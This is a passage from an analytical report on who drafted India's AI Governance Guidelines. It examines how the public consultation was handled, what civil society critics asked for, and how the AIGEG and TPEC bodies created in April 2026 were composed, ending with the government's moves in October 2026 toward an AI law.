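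Mohanty co-wrote this account and later joined the committee, so it is not a fully independent source. Its interviews were also anonymous. But he and Sahu published it eight months before MeitY formed the committee, and it fits what the government told Parliament in April 2023. The preference for light regulation clearly predated the committee.

Industry had wanted much the same thing. Nasscom described the Guidelines as putting into practice the model it had "consistently proposed", according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*. Nasscom could have influenced the text through Ghosh, a past president, but it was also reportedly part of the advisory group, and the subcommittee had set out to align its draft with Nasscom's work. As a trade association, Nasscom also has an interest in claiming credit for a policy it likes.

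MeitY already favoured light regulation when it chose the committee, so the members are less likely to have steered it that way. But that preference also makes its unexplained choice of members more important. The Economic Advisory Council had no seat, and none of the eleven members was publicly known for wanting stronger regulation. MeitY may not have meant to exclude that view, since people it already worked with were likely to share its outlook.

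MeitY probably set the direction, and the members filled in much of the detail, especially on risk categories, incentives and accountability. There is no documented case of the members persuading MeitY to change its position. The change of principles comes closest, because the subcommittee had already supplied a workable list and four members had helped to write the one that replaced it. But MeitY already shared the new list's preference for innovation.

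## What do critics say about who was represented, and what changed in 2026?

Critics of the Guidelines have written a good deal about the public consultation and the permanent bodies that the two panels proposed, but very little about who sat on the panels. A rights group that wants seats for civil society on a future body would probably have liked one on the drafting committee too, but it did not publish that complaint.

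### The panels' own membership

No named critic appears to have objected in print to either panel's membership, whether for leaving out rights groups, trade unions, affected communities and regulators or for including people with ties to industry.

Timing probably explains part of this. During the consultation in early 2025, the chairman was the only subcommittee member whose identity was widely known, and MeitY named no others until both panels had finished their work. Commenters could still have asked who the other members were, but the Centre for Internet & Society, for example, described the subcommittee's origin and task without asking.

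Later critics focused on the content of the Guidelines. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, criticised the reliance on industry self-regulation and the thin treatment of liability, but not the choice of authors. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, faults the Guidelines for not discussing the specific harms that religious minorities, oppressed castes, indigenous communities, and sexual and gender minorities face.

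That last complaint is close to one about membership, since people from those communities might have pressed for such a discussion. But the text lacks the discussion the two organisations wanted even though Bali, a committee member, studies bias in technology. A different membership might have helped, but it would not have been enough by itself.

Nobody on the drafting committee came from a rights group, a trade union, an organisation of affected people or a sector regulator. iSPIRT relies on volunteers, but it promotes digital infrastructure and does not represent the people who have to use it. The lack of published criticism doesn't mean that the groups left out were content.

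### The consultation

The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights organisation in New Delhi, made the most detailed complaints about MeitY's public consultation on the January 2025 report. It objected to the initial 20-day window, the English-only documents and the requirement to comment through an online form. The foundation argued that these limits kept out marginalised communities, smaller businesses and people who do not speak English. It asked the ministry to consult in several languages, hold public hearings, publish every submission and let people respond to one another's comments.

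The Foundation based these requests partly on the government's own Pre-legislative Consultation Policy of 2014. It would be a weak answer for MeitY to say that the policy is about legislation and the Guidelines are not binding. The drafting committee used the Guidelines to argue that India did not need a separate AI law for now, and people who wanted one had no later bill to comment on.

MeitY addressed the complaint about time by extending the deadline by a month, which gave people 52 days in all. According to Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*, stakeholders had asked for longer. The Foundation says it was one of them. But MeitY did not change the language or the format, and it does not appear to have published the submissions.

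Another possible reply is that the consultation drew more than 2,500 responses, by MeitY's later count. That shows it reached well beyond the usual handful of law firms and trade associations, but not whether the people the Foundation was worried about took part. Someone who reads only Tamil would have struggled with the documents however many other people responded. Publishing the submissions, or even a breakdown by language and type of respondent, would largely settle the point.

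Officials have also stressed the care that went into the text. Singh said that the committee "went through extensive deliberations" before the draft went out for comment, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network. In the preface to the Guidelines, Sood calls the approach "consensus-driven". In the foreword, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, writes that the framework should develop through "consistent dialogue" with experts, industry and civil society. In these statements, none of the three officials names a civil society group that took part or a passage that such a group changed.

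There is firmer evidence that MeitY did not exclude civil society entirely. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, thanked the ministry for including it in a roundtable on 7 October 2024 about building a "safe and trusted AI ecosystem". But the subcommittee already had a draft report that month, and Access Now does not say whether the participants discussed it. The roundtable may have come too late to affect the draft or been about something else.

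### What commenters got

Several submissions are public, in full or in summary, so readers can compare some of their requests with the final text. They include submissions from the Internet Freedom Foundation, the Centre for Internet & Society and Access Now, and a joint one from Dhirubhai Ambani University's law school and RegHorizon, a Swiss consulting firm. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, by Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, sets out their joint position.

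| Request | Who made it | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers mine public text and data for AI training | Dadhich and colleagues | Supported, with protection for copyright holders |
| Sort AI systems by level of risk | Dadhich and colleagues; Internet Freedom Foundation | Recommended, as a framework still to be written |
| Keep traceability rules away from encrypted messaging | Access Now | Privacy risks noted, no exemption |
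| Require outside audits by law | Internet Freedom Foundation | Voluntary at first, with some measures possibly binding later |
| Make transparency commitments mandatory for government bodies | Access Now | No special duty for government bodies |
| Include civil society in the new governance bodies | Centre for Internet & Society; Dadhich and colleagues | No seats set aside |

The most successful requests were compatible with the light regulation that MeitY already favoured, while requests for binding duties or for seats were the least successful. These are a small selection from more than 2,500 submissions, and the committee may have reached some of the same positions without prompting, so the table can't show that a comment caused a change.

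In *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, a November 2025 article in The Wire, the Internet Freedom Foundation similarly acknowledged that the Guidelines took up some ideas that civil society had pushed, including human oversight and ways for people to complain. It also thought the wording on certifying AI-generated content had improved since the draft. But it objected that the committee rarely turned these ideas into enforceable obligations, especially where the state itself uses AI for welfare or policing.

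### Being consulted and holding the pen

The Foundation's experience shows why a consultation is a poor substitute for a seat on the committee. People who answer a consultation see the text after its drafters have chosen the questions, the structure and the default answers. They submit one comment, and the drafters then decide which comments matter, how to change the wording and whether to explain their decisions. The drafting committee's terms of reference did not require it to answer comments.

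For example, in early 2025 the Foundation told MeitY that self-regulation alone would let commercial interests override public welfare. Mohanty, who favoured self-regulation, joined the committee and could argue for it there, but the Foundation had no way to respond when the committee put voluntary measures first.

A committee member can object to a sentence before it is final, suggest another and find out why colleagues disagree. A member can also refuse to sign, or at least threaten to, which makes it harder for the committee to claim unanimity. Membership does not guarantee that a proposal will be adopted, however. The committee turned down some of Mohanty's proposals, and a single rights advocate among eleven members could easily have lost the argument over binding rules.

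None of the drafting committee's eleven seats went to a rights group or a regulator. The need for a small committee does not explain this, though it is a good reason to limit the number of seats and leave most people to comment. Eleven people can agree on a text in four months, and a committee with a seat for every affected group probably could not.

### Criticism of the bodies that the panels proposed

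Dadhich and colleagues quote a passage of the January 2025 report in which the subcommittee suggested that the non-official members of its coordinating body could represent AI developers, companies that deploy AI, data providers, end-users and "data principals" (the Indian legal term for the people personal data is about). The technical secretariat inside MeitY would have drawn its staff from government, universities and industry.

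Two submissions warned that this secretariat was open to regulatory capture. The Centre for Internet & Society used the term in its usual sense, in which an overseer comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to oversee. It accepted that the secretariat needed experts from industry, but wanted a cap on their share of the seats, full disclosure of experts' affiliations, and members from civil society. It did not suggest a figure for the cap. These proposals were for the future secretariat, but a similar disclosure rule for the drafting committee would have required MeitY to list Bali's post at Microsoft in the annexure.

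Dadhich and colleagues were at least as worried about the government. They argued that a secretariat under MeitY might hold private companies to stricter rules than the state's own AI projects, which already benefit from exemptions in India's data protection law. They said large companies might also get better treatment than small ones. They proposed an independent body to oversee the secretariat, with members from universities, civil society, industry and the legislature. They wanted a similar mix on the coordinating committee, and suggested inviting the Indian states with the best record on AI.

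Access Now asked for less. It wanted the coordinating committee to take input from academics, civil society and researchers, which would not require giving them seats.

The drafting committee dropped both the secretariat and the non-official seats. In The Wire, the Internet Freedom Foundation welcomed the new bodies as a step towards stronger state capacity. But it objected that they would all fall under MeitY, with no legal guarantee of independence and no required seats for civil society or affected communities. The foundation was right about the seats but only partly right about MeitY at the time, because the drafting committee wanted the PSA, who is outside the ministry, to chair the main group.

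The drafting committee wanted the group to be "small and effective" and described its list of members as illustrative and open to review. The subcommittee had advised against setting up the new bodies by statute at this stage. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, it argued that the decision needed more analysis of gaps and unintended outcomes. These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but a small group without a statute depends heavily on the ministry that sets it up, so its membership matters more.

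### The governance group, as recommended and as created

On 13 April 2026 the ministry issued MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the order that created the main body. It differs from the drafting committee's proposal in several ways:

| | Recommended in November 2025 | Created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | None | Minister of state for Electronics and IT |
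| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecoms | MeitY, economic affairs, science and technology, telecoms |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, PSA's office | NITI Aayog's chief executive, PSA, chief economic adviser |
| Security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, and sector bodies such as the Reserve Bank | None |
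| Civil society | None | None |

The PSA became an ordinary member. MeitY has three of the ten seats and runs the group. Its minister is the chair, its junior minister is the vice-chair and its secretary is the convener. The Foundation's complaint about MeitY's control fits this arrangement much better than it did the original proposal.

A cabinet minister who chairs the group has more political weight with other departments than a scientific adviser would, and has to answer questions in Parliament. The disadvantage is that MeitY also promotes AI through the IndiaAI Mission, so the same minister is responsible for spreading the technology and for leading the group that studies its risks.

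Six of the group's nine duties follow the drafting committee's wording almost exactly. One of these six is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, although no regulator is a member. The other three duties are new and mostly economic. The group must draw up a ten-year plan for using AI, sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and assess in advance how AI will affect jobs, taking account of informal work and regional differences. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* traces the group to both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy. This origin may explain the new duties and the two economic seats. Even so, neither the labour ministry nor any trade union has a seat.

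### The expert committee, as recommended and as created

The drafting committee wanted TPEC to be a small group of experts covering five fields. MeitY set it up on the same day as AIGEG, with six members:

| Seat | Holder |
|---|---|
| Chair | MeitY's secretary |
| Academic | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras |
| Academic | Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar |
| Industry | Representative of Nasscom |
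| Industry | Representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) |
| Industry | Representative of the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT) |

The two professors cover frontier research and engineering, and the secretary covers public administration. There is no obvious specialist in the other two fields, law and national security. The industry bodies could send a lawyer, and DSCI has expertise in data security, but the drafting committee had asked for law enforcement experience.

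Industry holds half the seats on TPEC. Even the broadest plausible count of industry members on the drafting committee relied on past jobs and loose definitions, but on TPEC three trade bodies hold seats in their own right. This is more open, because everyone can see whom these members represent, but it also gives industry a formal place that no rights group, consumer body or union has. The Centre for Internet & Society had asked for a cap on industry's share and for members from civil society, and TPEC appears to have neither.

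The order names only one member of the drafting committee, Ravindran. TPEC therefore has someone who knows how the Guidelines came about, but he may have to advise on problems with a text he helped write.

Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes the committee as a standing advisory body. It can brief AIGEG on new capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps and foreign policy, but cannot make decisions. MeitY's secretary chairs TPEC and also sits on AIGEG, so the same official leads the discussion of the advice and helps decide what to do with it. No change in either body's membership since April appears to be public.

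### Objections to the new bodies

The sharpest published criticism of AIGEG comes from a retired senior civil servant in ThePrint's opinion article *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026). The writer objects that the defence and education ministries have no seat and that industry and academia are not permanent members, arguing that "Sporadic consultation is not the same as structural inclusion." The same distinction separated the Foundation from the drafting committee. The writer also doubts that the group can compel a reluctant ministry to act, and proposes a council above it, chaired by the prime minister.

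The article does not mention TPEC, where industry and academia do have permanent seats, though only as advisers. Its proposal also differs from the kind of inclusion rights groups wanted. The proposed council would have industry leaders and academic researchers, including specialists in law and ethics, but the article does not propose seats for civil society or affected communities.

Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, calls the exclusion of the telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities regulators a "notable gap" that had led to public discussion. The criticism appears in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which publishes such pieces as their authors' opinions and takes no position itself. Nadkarni does not name anyone else who raised the point, but the list of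 absent regulators matches the order.

The government's answer, as IndiaAI puts it, is that individual regulators keep their roles in their own fields. The objection is still stronger, because the Guidelines' approach depends on regulators applying existing law. Regulators are likely to be the first to see where that law fails, and AIGEG is responsible for studying those gaps. The government's answer does have some merit, since a central bank might find it harder to act independently if it sat in a group under a minister, and it does not need a seat to supervise how banks use AI.

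### Towards a law

Within weeks of the new bodies' creation, officials were discussing going further than the drafting committee had. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that they expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework covering AI companies that operate in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. They also planned consultations to identify jobs that AI would affect.

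The minister, Vaishnaw, took this up on 8 October, when he promised a consultation paper within a month on regulating AI, with a focus on safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

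This brings the government closer to the critics who wanted binding rules, although they had gained no seats in the meantime. Their arguments may not have persuaded the government, and a law centred on safety and deepfakes may not include the limits on state surveillance and discrimination that the Foundation asked for. The planned paper will invite comments from citizens and industry, but it is unclear whether anyone from a rights group or a regulator will help draft the law itself.
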